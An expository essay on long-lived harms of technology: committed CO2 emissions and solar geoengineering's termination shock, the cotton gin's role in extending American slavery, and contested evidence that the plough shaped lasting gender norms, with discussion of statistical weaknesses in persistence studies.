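"Committed emissions" are the CO2 that existing equipment will release if people use it for its normal lifetime. To estimate them, researchers list the world's power stations, vehicles, factories and boilers by age, subtract each one's age from its expected lifetime, and multiply the remaining years by its yearly emissions. For example, six gigawatts of new coal plants running 55% of the time would generate about 29 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would emit 26 million tonnes a year, or about a billion tonnes over 40 years.

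The first global estimate of this kind, in 2010, was 496 billion tonnes. In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that equipment existing in 2018 would emit 658 billion tonnes. The world had emitted well over 200 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in between, but the total still rose because companies and households had bought so much new equipment.

Fossil fuels and cement will release about 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, according to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency of the main annual study of emissions. As a rough estimate, if today's equipment wore out evenly over 35 years and nobody replaced it with more of the same, emissions would fall in a straight line to zero and total half of 38.2 × 35, or about 670 billion tonnes. A lifetime of 30 or 40 years would give about 570 or 760 billion tonnes.

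CSIRO puts the remaining carbon budget, the amount people can still emit with an even chance of staying below a given level of warming, at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. So normal use of existing equipment would take the world past 1.5°C and probably 1.7°C, but not 2°C. Deforestation and other changes in land use add about 5 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, they would use up what existing equipment leaves of the 2°C budget in roughly 70 years.

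"Committed" emissions depend on how long plants run, so they are less certain than the word suggests. Seto and colleagues report an estimate that the world's power stations would emit another 307 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for 40 years. The figure was 98 billion for a 20-year life and 578 billion for a 60-year life. Governments and owners can decide to close a plant early, so these estimates mainly measure how much equipment somebody would have to write off.

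### Why the warming lasts

Land and sea absorb about half of the CO2 people emit, and the rest stays in the air. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (2026) finds that the share staying in the air has risen over the past six decades. The rise could cut the remaining carbon budget by 23 to 48 billion tonnes compared with a constant share of 44%, a loss of up to about a year of fossil fuel emissions.

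Unlike CFCs, which break down in the atmosphere, CO2 only moves between the air, living things, the sea and rock. Plants and the surface of the sea take up some of it within years or decades. Currents then carry dissolved carbon into the deep ocean over centuries. CO2 also makes seawater more acidic and uses up the carbonate that helps the sea absorb it, so the sea cannot take it all. Over thousands of years, chalky sediment on the seabed dissolves and restores some of this capacity. Only the slow weathering of rocks removes the last of the extra CO2, over hundreds of thousands of years.

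In 2013 Fortunat Joos and colleagues compared a range of models and fitted a formula to the share of a pulse of CO2 that is still in the air after t years. With rounded numbers, it is:

0.22 + 0.22e^(−t/394) + 0.28e^(−t/36.5) + 0.28e^(−t/4.3)

The formula gives 41% after a century and 24% after a thousand years. Its first term stays constant because the formula covers only the first thousand years, and rock weathering has very little effect in that time.

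After emissions stop, temperature falls even more slowly than CO2. The deep ocean is still cold, so it draws heat from the surface and limits today's warming. As the deep ocean warms, it absorbs less heat, which roughly cancels the cooling from falling CO2. In 2009, Susan Solomon and colleagues found that temperatures would stay high for at least a thousand years after emissions stopped.

Fossil fuels do harm both through continued use and through the CO2 they leave in the air. If all CO2 emissions stopped tomorrow, the world would warm little further, but it would not cool for many generations. Machines can take CO2 out of the air, but so far only in tiny amounts and at high cost.

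### What cheap solar power shows about lock-in

The prices of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have both fallen by about 90% since 2010. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of the total number made, and ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89%. This is the kind of increasing return in Arthur's model, but it now helps the newer technology. Germany and other countries paid high prices for solar power in the 2000s, when it could not compete, and Chinese factories then greatly expanded production. Unruh (2002) had argued that escaping carbon lock-in might require a force from outside the system, and these subsidies are a plausible example.

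Solar and wind supplied more than 17% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025). Growth in total CO2 emissions, including those from land use, slowed to 0.3% a year over the past decade, from 1.7% in the decade before. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the previous decade.

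Fossil emissions are expected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first fall since 2020, though the projection ranges from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026) reports that Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the study, attributes about half of the fall to the war in Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz and raised oil prices. Emissions also dipped in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, as Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) notes, and rose again each time.

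Clean technology now meets most new energy demand, which is the more lasting change. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) estimates that solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of this year's increase in demand. That is not enough for a lasting fall in emissions, and We Demain reports that the share of extra emissions they offset will probably stay between 64% and 79% until 2028. Coal emissions are still rising by 0.6%. BritCham Singapore's *CO2 to hit record in 2025* (2025) reports that China added 231 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first eight months of 2025 while still building coal plants.

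This evidence counts against a strong version of carbon lock-in, which holds that even a cheaper rival could not get started. Price seems to explain much of the world's long dependence on fossil fuels, since buyers switched quickly once solar power became cheap. A weaker version still looks right, because old power stations, boilers and cars mostly keep running even where new technology accounts for many of the sales. Unruh called carbon lock-in persistent, not permanent. On Walker's scale, fossil fuels are probably entrenched in electricity generation and closer to embedded in uses such as aviation and steelmaking, where substitutes still cost much more.

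### Solar geoengineering

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet without waiting for emissions to fall. In the most studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Volcanoes do the same thing naturally. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree the following year. In the critical essay *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, Malm (2022) accepts that no other technology could lower global temperatures immediately, but objects that this one treats the symptoms and not the cause.

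Solar geoengineering would leave CO2 in the air, where it would keep making the sea more acidic, and governments might feel less pressure to cut emissions. Both are standard objections that appear in Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*. The droplets used to reflect sunlight fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for as long as people wanted the cooling. Because CO2 lasts so long, that could mean centuries unless somebody removed it from the air.

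If the spraying stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would return, which researchers call "termination shock". *A Fate Worse Than Warming* allows for a buffer of several months after a stop, during which somebody could restart the spraying. After that, most of the hidden warming would probably arrive within a decade or two. If the droplets had been hiding 1.5°C of warming and two thirds of it returned in ten years, the planet would warm by 1°C in that decade, about four times the current rate of roughly 0.25°C per decade. Farmers and wildlife would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming had come gradually.

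Rendall's 2026 article on nuclear lock-in, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, argues that geoengineering involves the same trade-off as nuclear deterrence. It would reduce the everyday harm of climate change but create the risk of a rare and much greater disaster, and later generations would bear most of that risk. If the chance of a lasting interruption to geoengineering were only 0.5% a year, a government would have little reason to worry about it during its own term, but over 200 years the chance would be 63%. A nuclear war or a terrible pandemic could cause the interruption, so the rapid warming that followed, known as termination shock, might come when the world was already devastated.

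The danger depends on whether anyone could keep spraying. In 2018 Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued that fairly simple policies, such as keeping spare equipment in several countries, could make termination shock very unlikely. Any country with aircraft and money would have a strong reason to restart the spraying. *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* replies that this assumes far too much about international cooperation and trust. Parker and Irvine's case seems good for accidents, sabotage or one government's change of mind, but much weaker for a catastrophe that left no country able to fly the planes.

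The comparison with nuclear weapons works best if governments use geoengineering as a substitute for cutting emissions. The warming masked by the spraying would then grow every year, and so would the sudden warming if the spraying stopped. If governments also cut emissions and removed CO2 from the air, they could gradually phase out the spraying. Nuclear disarmament has no equivalent, because the knowledge of how to build the weapons will remain.

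No country has yet tried to cool the planet this way, so governments can still decide without dismantling anything. But *Sleepwalking into lock-in* (McKinnon, 2018) warns that research could itself lead to lock-in, and argues that rules for research should include ways to detect and stop this. A large programme would create laboratories, careers and companies that depend on it, much as Sweden's and Switzerland's nuclear weapons projects gained defenders without building a bomb. Banning research would also be risky, because a government facing a climate emergency might then start spraying with little idea of the effects.

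## The cotton gin: a machine that extended slavery

A cotton gin separates cotton fibre from its seeds. Eli Whitney built a new kind in 1793 while staying on a plantation in Georgia, and patented it in March 1794. The gin did harm mainly by making slavery more profitable, whereas exploding a bomb or burning coal is harmful in itself. The number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860. Prologue Magazine (2004) reports that Whitney had thought a machine that reduced manual work might help to end slavery.

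### Why saving labour increased the demand for it

American farmers grew two main kinds of cotton. Sea Island cotton had long fibres that came away easily from its smooth seeds, but it grew mainly along the coast. Upland or "short-staple" cotton could grow across much of the inland South, but its fibres clung to its fuzzy seeds. Cleaning it took so long that planters near Whitney's hosts could not make a profit. Whitney's gin used wire teeth to pull the fibres through a metal grate too narrow for the seeds. One machine could clean up to fifty pounds a day, according to the National Archives' *Patent for Cotton Gin (1794)*.

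The gin sped up only the cleaning. People still had to plant, weed and pick cotton by hand, because every early attempt at a mechanical harvester failed. As an invented example, suppose a bale needed 15 days of field work and 20 days of cleaning, and the gin cut the cleaning to one day. Each bale would then take 16 days instead of 35. But if faster cleaning made it worthwhile to grow a hundred bales where planters had grown one, the total would rise from 35 days to 1,600, and 1,500 of those would be in the field. This is roughly what happened. DocsTeach's *Eli Whitney's Cotton Gin Patent Drawing* explains that cotton became so profitable that planters wanted much more land and many more enslaved workers.

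### Cotton output and forced migration

The cotton figures below come from Macmillan's textbook *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves* and UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)*. The population figures come from the US census and are rounded.

| Year | Bales of cotton | Cotton's share of US exports | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | About 3,000 | Under 5% | 0.7 million |
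| 1820 | Over 330,000 | 32% | 1.5 million |
| 1860 | About 3.8 million | Over 57% | 4.0 million |

The rise in the enslaved population is weaker evidence of the gin's harm than it seems. The whole American population grew about eightfold over the same 70 years, while the enslaved population grew less than sixfold. Congress banned the import of enslaved Africans in 1807, and *Slavery*, a chapter by Engerman, Sutch and Wright in a standard collection of American historical statistics, reports that almost all the growth after that came from births. Many of these people would probably have been born even without the gin. The cotton boom had more influence on whether they were born free, and on where their owners sent them, than on whether they were born at all.

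Between 1810 and 1860, Mississippi's enslaved population rose from about 17,000 to 437,000, while Virginia's rose by only a quarter, from about 393,000 to 491,000. If Virginia's had grown at the national rate, it would have reached about 1.3 million. Most of the missing 800,000 were people whom owners had forced to move south and west, or their descendants. Engerman and colleagues cite estimates that about half of those who moved went with their owners and half were sold, often away from their families.

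Much of the land they worked had belonged to Native Americans. According to The American Yawp's *The Cotton Revolution*, the federal government surveyed millions of acres under the Indian Removal Act of 1830 and auctioned them off for as little as 40 cents an acre.

### What held slavery in place

By 1860 the people held in slavery were worth more than $3 billion to their owners, ten times as much as in 1805. They accounted for 44% of all wealth in the cotton states in 1859. Freeing them without compensating their owners would have wiped out the largest part of the owners' fortunes, and full compensation would have cost nearly fifty times what the federal government spent in 1860. Owners who put their money into people had less to invest in anything else, so the South lagged in factories, transport and schools.

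The Natchez branch of the Bank of the United States lent so freely to Mississippi planters in the 1830s that after a financial collapse in 1839 it owned plantations and enslaved people itself, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*.

The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives, and extra votes for president, by counting three fifths of their enslaved residents, who could not vote. State laws also kept slavery from ending gradually through owners freeing people. Nat Turner led a rebellion of enslaved people in Virginia in 1831, and within five years nearly every Southern state had banned owners from freeing anyone without the approval of a court or legislature. The 1860 census counted only 3,018 people freed, fewer than one in a thousand enslaved people.

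Most white Southerners did not own slaves. The share of families that did fell from 36% in 1830 to 25% in 1860, so slaveholders depended on the support of people who gained little from slavery. A doctrine of racial hierarchy helped secure that support by ranking even the poorest white person above any Black person. In 1861 Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, called this supposed inequality the cornerstone of the new government.

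### An end by war

The Civil War of 1861–1865 and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery. No invention had made it obsolete. People kept picking cotton by hand for another three quarters of a century, until mechanical pickers became widespread after 1940. Cotton growers also kept using the gin, which shows that they could use it without slavery.

It is uncertain how long slavery would have lasted without the Civil War. Engerman and colleagues find few signs that it was crumbling in 1860, since escapes were rare, revolts were not becoming more common and the price of enslaved people was at a record high. But governments elsewhere had been abolishing slavery for nearly a century, and plantation discipline broke down wherever the Union army came near. Slavery's hold resembles what Walker calls the embeddedness of nuclear weapons, a condition that looks immovable but is not permanent.

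### How much depended on Whitney

The cotton gin is famous, but Bisno (2026), in *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, complains that very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself. The main exception is Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003), which challenges the usual story.

People had used roller gins since at least the fifth century. By the 1780s many American planters had foot-powered ones, and in 1788 Joseph Eve offered a self-feeding machine that ran on animal, wind or water power. Lakwete writes that planters used the foot gin on short-staple cotton too, which contradicts the common claim that Whitney's gin was the first to clean it. Whitney's gin was faster, but it damaged the fibre. Hodgen Holmes patented a gentler version with fine-toothed saws in 1796, and Lienhard, an engineer and historian, notes that this design eventually prevailed.

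AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. The records behind this estimate are mostly second-hand and unreliable. If a comparable machine would otherwise have arrived that much later, Whitney is responsible for only 14–35% of the 72 years between the invention and abolition. His share may be lower because several other mechanics were working on gins, although one of them, Holmes, was adapting Whitney's design.

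AI Impacts also found that cotton production was already growing quickly before 1793 and continued on a similar path afterward. This is a weaker objection to the gin's importance, because fast growth is easy from a crop as small as 3,000 bales, and it might soon have stopped without a cheap way to clean upland cotton.

The gin would have mattered much less without British demand for cotton. Inventors such as Richard Arkwright had mechanised spinning, and Britain's new mills needed far more cotton than existing growers supplied. The price of enslaved people in New Orleans rose and fell largely with British demand for American cotton.

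Better cotton plants mattered too. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) uses records covering 6,200 enslaved workers on 142 plantations. The average amount one person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862, and the paper attributes most of the increase to new varieties, especially ones bred from Mexican cotton with large bolls (the pods that hold the fibre), which were easier to pick.

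The historian Edward Baptist disagrees, arguing in *Correcting an Incorrect "Corrective"* (2015) that intense coercion explains the increase. The timing supports the seed explanation, since by one estimate daily picking more than doubled when a variety called Petit Gulf arrived in the late 1820s. But easier picking did not by itself oblige anyone to pick more. Enslaved people got no share of the gain, and owners could use violence to make sure that better plants led to larger harvests rather than shorter days.

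*Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) reports that total cotton output rose sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860, while output per worker rose about fourfold. That implies about fifteen times as many workers in cotton. The enslaved population grew only a little over fourfold, so planters must have moved many people from other crops into cotton. New land also raised output. By 1840, a worker in the newer cotton states produced twice as much as one in the older states.

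### Whether slavery was already dying

People who say the gin rescued slavery assume that slavery was in decline. UNCG Libraries, for example, say it was dying because Europe was buying less tobacco. Northern states were also abolishing slavery, and the number of free Black people in Virginia more than doubled between 1790 and 1810.

Slavery may have been weakening in Virginia and Maryland in the 1780s, but there is little sign of this in South Carolina or Georgia. Georgia had banned slavery until 1750, yet by 1770 Black people made up more than 40% of its population, and nearly all of them were enslaved. Southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 also insisted on protecting the African slave trade for another 20 years, which suggests they did not expect slavery to disappear.

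The economic historian Gavin Wright thinks that growing cotton did not require slavery. In *Slavery and Anglo-American Capitalism Revisited* (2020), he contrasts cotton, which farmers could grow efficiently on any scale, with sugar, which required large investments. Planters used enslaved workers to grow cotton because they already owned them and were looking for a profitable new crop. Wright suggests that if the United States had abolished slavery in 1790, free families might have settled the cotton lands as they settled Ohio and Indiana.

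After emancipation, much of the new cotton came from white farmers in the Piedmont, the hilly country east of the Appalachians, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool was back to its pre-war level. This supports Wright's claim, though imperfectly, because railways had by then reached areas that planters had neglected, and landowners still used violence and restrictive laws to hold down the cost of Black labour.

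If Wright is correct, the gin's effect depended on the earlier political decision to keep slavery. Had the country abolished it, the same machine would mostly have enriched small farmers. Some form of cheap ginning was likely to arrive within a few decades even without Whitney, and it would have made slavery more valuable wherever slavery was still legal. The gin probably did extend slavery and make it harder to abolish, but much less of that effect depended on Whitney personally.

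### Attitudes in former slaveholding counties

Slavery may still affect how white Southerners think, more than 160 years after it became illegal. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) combined the 1860 census with surveys from 2006 to 2011 of more than 40,000 white people in 1,329 Southern counties. They compared people in counties where slavery had been more and less common, adjusting for 1860 conditions such as farm size, land values and railway access.

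The share of white people who now call themselves Democrats is 2 to 3 percentage points lower in counties where the enslaved share of the 1860 population was 20 points higher. Their support for affirmative action is also about 3 points lower in those counties, and their racial resentment is higher by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. In separate surveys, white people's preference for their own race was about 7 points stronger on a 100-point scale, but those surveys covered only about 50 counties. These effects are small for individuals but large enough to matter in close elections.

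Counties with more slavery may have differed in ways that the census did not record. To deal with this, Acharya and colleagues used the suitability of each county's soil and climate for cotton:

1. They predicted the enslaved share of each county's population in 1860 from its suitability for cotton.
2. They tested whether this predicted share, instead of the actual one, was related to attitudes today.

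This method works only if good cotton land affects modern attitudes solely through slavery. Nobody can prove that, but the study found little or no similar pattern outside the South, where good cotton land had not led to slavery. The effects estimated this way were 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as before, though less precise. The method is also useful for judging the gin, because it isolates the slavery that cotton brought to a place. But it compares counties within the South, so it can't show how the whole region would have turned out without the cotton boom.

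Acharya and colleagues found that their results barely changed when they adjusted for how many Black people live in each area now, which could itself make white people more hostile. Migration and present income gaps did not explain the results either. The researchers propose that emancipation gave white landowners a strong reason to encourage racism. The landowners wanted to keep Black workers' wages low and stop them from voting, and they needed other white people's help. In this account, parents then passed the attitudes on to their children.

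Some of their evidence fits this well. Counties where the enslaved share of the population had been 10 percentage points higher had nearly two more lynchings of Black people per 100,000 residents between 1882 and 1930. Tractors reduced landowners' need for Black labour, and the link between slavery and white residents' politics today is weaker where tractors spread early. In counties that gained no tractors in the 1930s, a 10-point higher enslaved share goes with a 1.8-point lower share of white people who are Democrats today, compared with 0.2 points where tractors spread fastest. The evidence on families is thinner, coming from 241 Southern students whose racial attitudes still resembled their parents' three decades later.

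The most specific criticism is about when white attitudes diverged. Acharya and colleagues argued, based partly on 1851 elections in Georgia and Mississippi, that these attitudes did not differ much between high- and low-slavery areas before the war. Bateman and Schickler (2023) replied in *Deeper Roots* that the parties in those elections were largely the old ones under new names, so party loyalty hid differences over slavery. They also examined votes in state legislatures and found, for instance, that Virginia members from areas with more slavery were more likely to support stopping free Black people from learning to read or write.

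In *Deeper Roots*, a Broadstreet blog post summarizing their article, Bateman and Schickler accept that slavery has had a lasting effect on white attitudes but deny that the effect can be traced to emancipation in particular. In *Slavery, Politics, and Causality* (2023), Acharya, Blackwell and Sen restate their view that pre-war attitudes cannot easily explain the pattern. Bateman and Schickler seem to have the stronger argument, since the legislative votes are direct evidence of earlier differences. The case of the plough raises more general statistical doubts about studies that span centuries.

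### The descendants of enslaved people

Emancipation freed enslaved people but gave them almost no property. In a 2022 study, Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues estimated that the average white American had about 60 times as much wealth as the average Black American in 1860. The ratio fell to about 10 by 1920 but has since fallen only to about 6. Acharya and colleagues report that in 1925 Black farmers in former high-slavery counties were less likely than those elsewhere in the South to own their farms. Counties with more slavery in 1860 also tend to have wider income gaps between Black and white residents today, although this relationship has weakened a good deal since 1940.

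Health shows a similar pattern. PsyPost's *Historical slavery predicts modern mortality gaps between Black and white Americans* describes a study that found the link between slavery and these gaps operates mainly through social and economic differences.

These comparisons are between places or races, so they don't show what happened to particular families. Two studies come closer by comparing the descendants of people enslaved until the war with those of Black people who were already free. Bruce Sacerdote found in 2005 that the first group caught up in literacy and schooling within about two generations. Lukas Althoff and Hugo Reichardt followed families for longer through linked census records, and reported in 2024 that the first group still has less education, income and wealth than the second.

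Althoff and Reichardt attribute most of the lasting gap to where families were when they became free. Many were in the Deep South, where states later passed the harshest Jim Crow segregation laws. The cotton boom had helped put them there, but most of those laws came decades after slavery ended, and the states could have chosen not to pass them.

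## The plough: measuring social effects over centuries

Farmers in Mesopotamia began using the plough, a blade pulled through the soil by animals or people to prepare it for planting, around the fourth millennium BC. Some economists believe that ploughing changed how societies divided work between men and women, and that the change still affects countries where few people farm. If so, this effect is far older than the racial attitudes that researchers have traced to slavery in former cotton counties. It is also harder to demonstrate, because few records show what people believed in the centuries between the plough's adoption and today.

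### Boserup's hypothesis

The Danish economist Ester Boserup set out the idea in *Woman's Role in Economic Development* (1970). She compared plough farming with shifting cultivation, in which people clear a patch of land, work it with hoes and digging sticks, and later move on. Women do much of the work in shifting cultivation. Ploughing favours men, because pulling a plough or controlling the animal that pulls it takes grip and upper-body strength. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, which women and children usually did. Ploughing is also harder to combine with childcare than hoeing, because a mother can't easily leave an ox in the middle of a field when a child needs her.

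Boserup thought that men in plough societies came to work in the fields and women in the home, and that people began to see this division as natural. Their descendants kept this belief after leaving farming. She also linked the plough to the custom of women living in seclusion and wearing a veil.

The hypothesis concerns only work outside the home, and it does not imply that the plough made women worse off, since hoeing is hard labour. The case for calling the after-effect a harm is stronger today, because physical strength is irrelevant to most office jobs and a norm that keeps women out of them has lost its original justification.

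### From old farms to living people

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested the hypothesis with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database that describes 1,265 ethnic groups before they industrialised. Of the 1,156 groups with information on ploughing, 159 used the plough.

The researchers first checked whether women farmed less in plough societies. On a scale from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women farm), the average group scored about 3. Groups with the plough scored 0.88 points lower than similar groups without it. A smaller, more detailed sample showed that women in plough societies did less of every farm task, including planting and harvesting.

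Next they estimated how many people alive today have ancestors who used the plough:

1. They took a map of where people speak each of 7,612 languages, and matched every language to a group in the Atlas.
2. They combined this with population estimates for squares of land about a kilometre across.
3. For each country, they added up the people whose language group had used the plough and divided by the total population.

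A country where 60% of people belong to such groups scores 0.6. Alesina and colleagues compared these scores with the position of women in the 2000s, adjusting for climate, early political and economic development, and present income. The last column below gives the estimated difference between a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough and one where nobody's did.

| Outcome | Average country | Difference with the plough |
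|---|---|---|
| Women in the labour force | 51% | −12.4 points |
| Firms with a woman among the main owners | 35% | −15.2 points |
| Seats in parliament held by women | 12% | −4.8 points |

The result for parliament is clear only after adjusting for income, because plough countries tend to be richer and richer countries elect more women.

Attitudes followed the same pattern. Respondents to an international survey said whether they agreed that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In districts where everyone's ancestors had used the plough, people were 19 percentage points more likely to agree than in districts where nobody's had. When Alesina and colleagues compared districts within the same country, this gap fell to 10 points and the gap in women's employment disappeared. They suspected that district was too imprecise a measure of a person's ancestry. In census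 data from eight countries, which record ethnicity directly, women from plough-using groups were 4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than other women in the same district.

### Wheat land and millet land

People who already thought women belonged at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues used the same method as the study of slavery and cotton land, applied to the soil and climate where each group's ancestors lived. Ploughs help a great deal with wheat, barley and rye, because farmers must prepare a lot of land for these crops in a short time. They help much less with sorghum and millet, which people use for similar foods and which give similar yields. When the researchers predicted plough use from the land's suitability for each set of crops, the estimated effect on the labour force rose from 12.4 to 21.6 points.

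The study's own figures give reason to doubt the assumption that the type of land affects women's work today only through the plough. Ancestral land suited to wheat raised a country's plough score by 0.74 and lowered women's participation by 10.6 points, which implies a plough effect of about 14 points (10.6 divided by 0.74), close to the simpler estimate. But land suited to millet had no clear effect on ploughing and was associated with 19 points more participation, so something else about millet regions must affect women's work. A standard statistical test also rejects the assumption for women's employment, though not for firm ownership or seats in parliament. The 14-point figure therefore seems more believable than 21.6, but if millet land affects women's work in some way other than through the plough, wheat land might too.

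### The children of immigrants

Laws and job markets could keep women at home even if no beliefs about women's work had survived from the days of the plough. Alesina and colleagues tried to separate the effect of beliefs from that of laws and job markets by comparing people who grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different ones. These people face the same laws and job market but may have learned different values at home.

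In the United States, immigrants' daughters with a plough heritage were 4 to 6 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Among married women the gap was 9 to 14 points, and a husband's plough heritage also made his wife less likely to work. In Europe, immigrants' children with a plough heritage were 7 to 9 points more likely to say that men should come first when jobs are scarce. By comparing these gaps with the earlier ones, the researchers estimated that beliefs account for between a third and a half of the plough's total effect.

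People who emigrate are not typical of their home country. The European result also shrinks by about half without the adjustment for income in the parents' country, and that adjustment is questionable because the plough may itself have influenced how rich a country became. *Persistence* (2023), a re-analysis of seven similar studies, corrected for a similar problem in the American data and found no significant effect. These problems weaken the evidence that families pass the norm down.

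### Why neighbouring countries can mislead

Countries near each other tend to have similar crops, religions, incomes and customs, which makes chance patterns look like strong evidence. Suppose 100 countries fall into ten regions, and the countries within each region are almost identical. A researcher finds a correlation of 0.4 between an ancient practice and a modern attitude. In 100 independent countries, chance would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 10,000 tries. But the researcher in effect has only ten independent cases, so chance would produce it about one time in four.

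The economist Morgan Kelly has pressed this objection since 2019. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied basic checks for geographical patterns to 25 well-known studies and found that the effects typically fell by more than half. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrated the problem by repeatedly simulating 250 towns, each with two unrelated characteristics that varied gradually across the map. A common method produced a significant relationship between the two in 38% of the simulations, when it should have done so in about 5%.

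They then re-tested 30 published studies, including one of the plough's effect on women in the labour force. When they replaced plough use with random noise that had a similar geographical pattern, the original method gave a "significant" effect of the noise 30% of the time.

Researchers usually measure significance with the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and conventionally want it below 0.05. The p-value for the plough result was originally below 0.001 and rose to 0.045 when Conley and Kelly adjusted for world region and distance from the equator. A more thorough adjustment for geography gave 0.18 or 0.28, depending on how they calculated the margin of error. Only 2 of the 30 studies stayed below 0.05. The p-value for the study of white attitudes in former slave counties rose from 0.013 to 0.20.

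Giuliano and Nunn do not seem to have published a reply to this test, but the 2013 study contains partial answers. Its results hold when it excludes either Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, and when it compares countries only within continents. The census comparison is between women in the same district. Immigrants from different regions also live near one another, although those from neighbouring countries still have much in common.

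The census comparison has a different weakness. In Chile, Cambodia, Malaysia and Nepal, more than 90% of the women came from plough-using groups, so the study mostly compared a large majority with small minorities. Minority women might work more because their families are poorer, and the study adjusted for education but not for household income. Bolivia is a better test because the two groups there are about equal in size, and the gap was 3.5 points.

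Adjusting for geography can also hide a real effect. If the plough shaped gender roles across much of Europe and Asia, and its absence shaped them across much of Africa, the best evidence is the difference between those regions, which the adjustment discounts. Conley and Kelly accept that an insignificant result doesn't show there was no effect. They think the available data can't settle whether history's legacies are overwhelming or trivial.

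### The missing centuries

Most of these studies compare two moments and leave out the time between them. For example, two countries might differ in 1700, with women rarely working outside the home in the one with a history of ploughing but often doing so in the other. By 1900 this difference has vanished, but in 1930 the plough country's government bars married women from public jobs, and in 2000 fewer women work there than in the other country. A researcher with data only for 1700 and 2000 would think the difference had lasted three centuries.

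Something like this may have happened in a study of antisemitism in Germany. Towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death of the 1340s were more violent towards them in the 1920s, but the medieval attacks barely predict where riots broke out in the 1800s. One explanation is that the hatred survived and surfaced only when conditions were right. *Persistence* questions this explanation, which is hard to test because it can account for both outbreaks and quiet periods.

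Alesina and colleagues found similar effects of the plough on women's work and political office in the 1950s and 1960s, which rules out a very recent cause, but they could not go back further. They also had no adoption dates for most groups, so they could not check whether a longer history of ploughing has a stronger effect. About 70% of the Atlas's descriptions date from 1900 to 1950. For those groups, the data directly cover a gap of only 50 to 100 years, and the longer history is inferred.

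### The cases nobody publishes

Journals prefer striking results, and a finding that an ancient custom had no lasting effect is rarely striking. Suppose researchers test 100 old customs, of which 10 really have lasting effects. Their tests detect 8 of those 10 and give false alarms for 5% of the other 90, or 4 to 5 customs. If journals publish only the positive results, about a third of the published effects are false. Now suppose that geography raises the rate of false alarms to 20%. It raised the rate at least that high in about half the studies that Conley and Kelly checked with noise. The tests would then give 18 false alarms, and more than two thirds of the published effects would be false.

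Researchers can also test many outcomes and report the best, though this is a less serious problem for the plough result than geography. *Persistence* reports that the plough's effect on women's employment is no longer significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, but that re-analysis started from a less precise estimate of the effect. The original estimate was about four times its standard error, which is large enough to remain significant after a correction for dozens of outcomes.

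Boserup's claim about the past is the best supported. Women farmed less where people used the plough, including in a sample of societies that anthropologists had chosen to be independent of one another. The claim about the present is plausible but unproven. If the effect is real, comparisons between women living in the same place suggest it is closer to 5 points than 12.

### What makes norms last or fade

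Alesina and colleagues suggest several reasons why a norm might persist after the work that created it has ended. Governments may write it into laws on property, voting or parental leave. A country where few women work may specialise in heavy industry, which then offers few jobs that employers think suitable for women. Religion may also help pass on the norm, since adjusting for it reduces the estimated effect on the labour force by a fifth. People also save effort by following inherited rules of thumb instead of working out every decision afresh.

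Those rules are more useful where the climate is stable. A planting date that worked for a farmer's grandparents will probably work again if rainfall has hardly changed for ten generations, but a farmer who follows custom may lose the harvest if rainfall changes a great deal from one generation to the next. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) tested whether climate stability affects how long culture lasts. They measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. They found that people whose ancestors lived in less stable climates now care less about tradition and have kept less of their ancestors' culture.

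Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this study and found major inconsistencies between the published description and the computer code. Giuliano and Nunn published a correction, but it left several of these unresolved. Using code that matched the text, Bertoli and colleagues found a "more nuanced" relationship. In Conley and Kelly's full test, the link between climate and tradition had a p-value of 0.07, lower than in most of the 30 studies. The idea makes sense, but the evidence for it is still modest.

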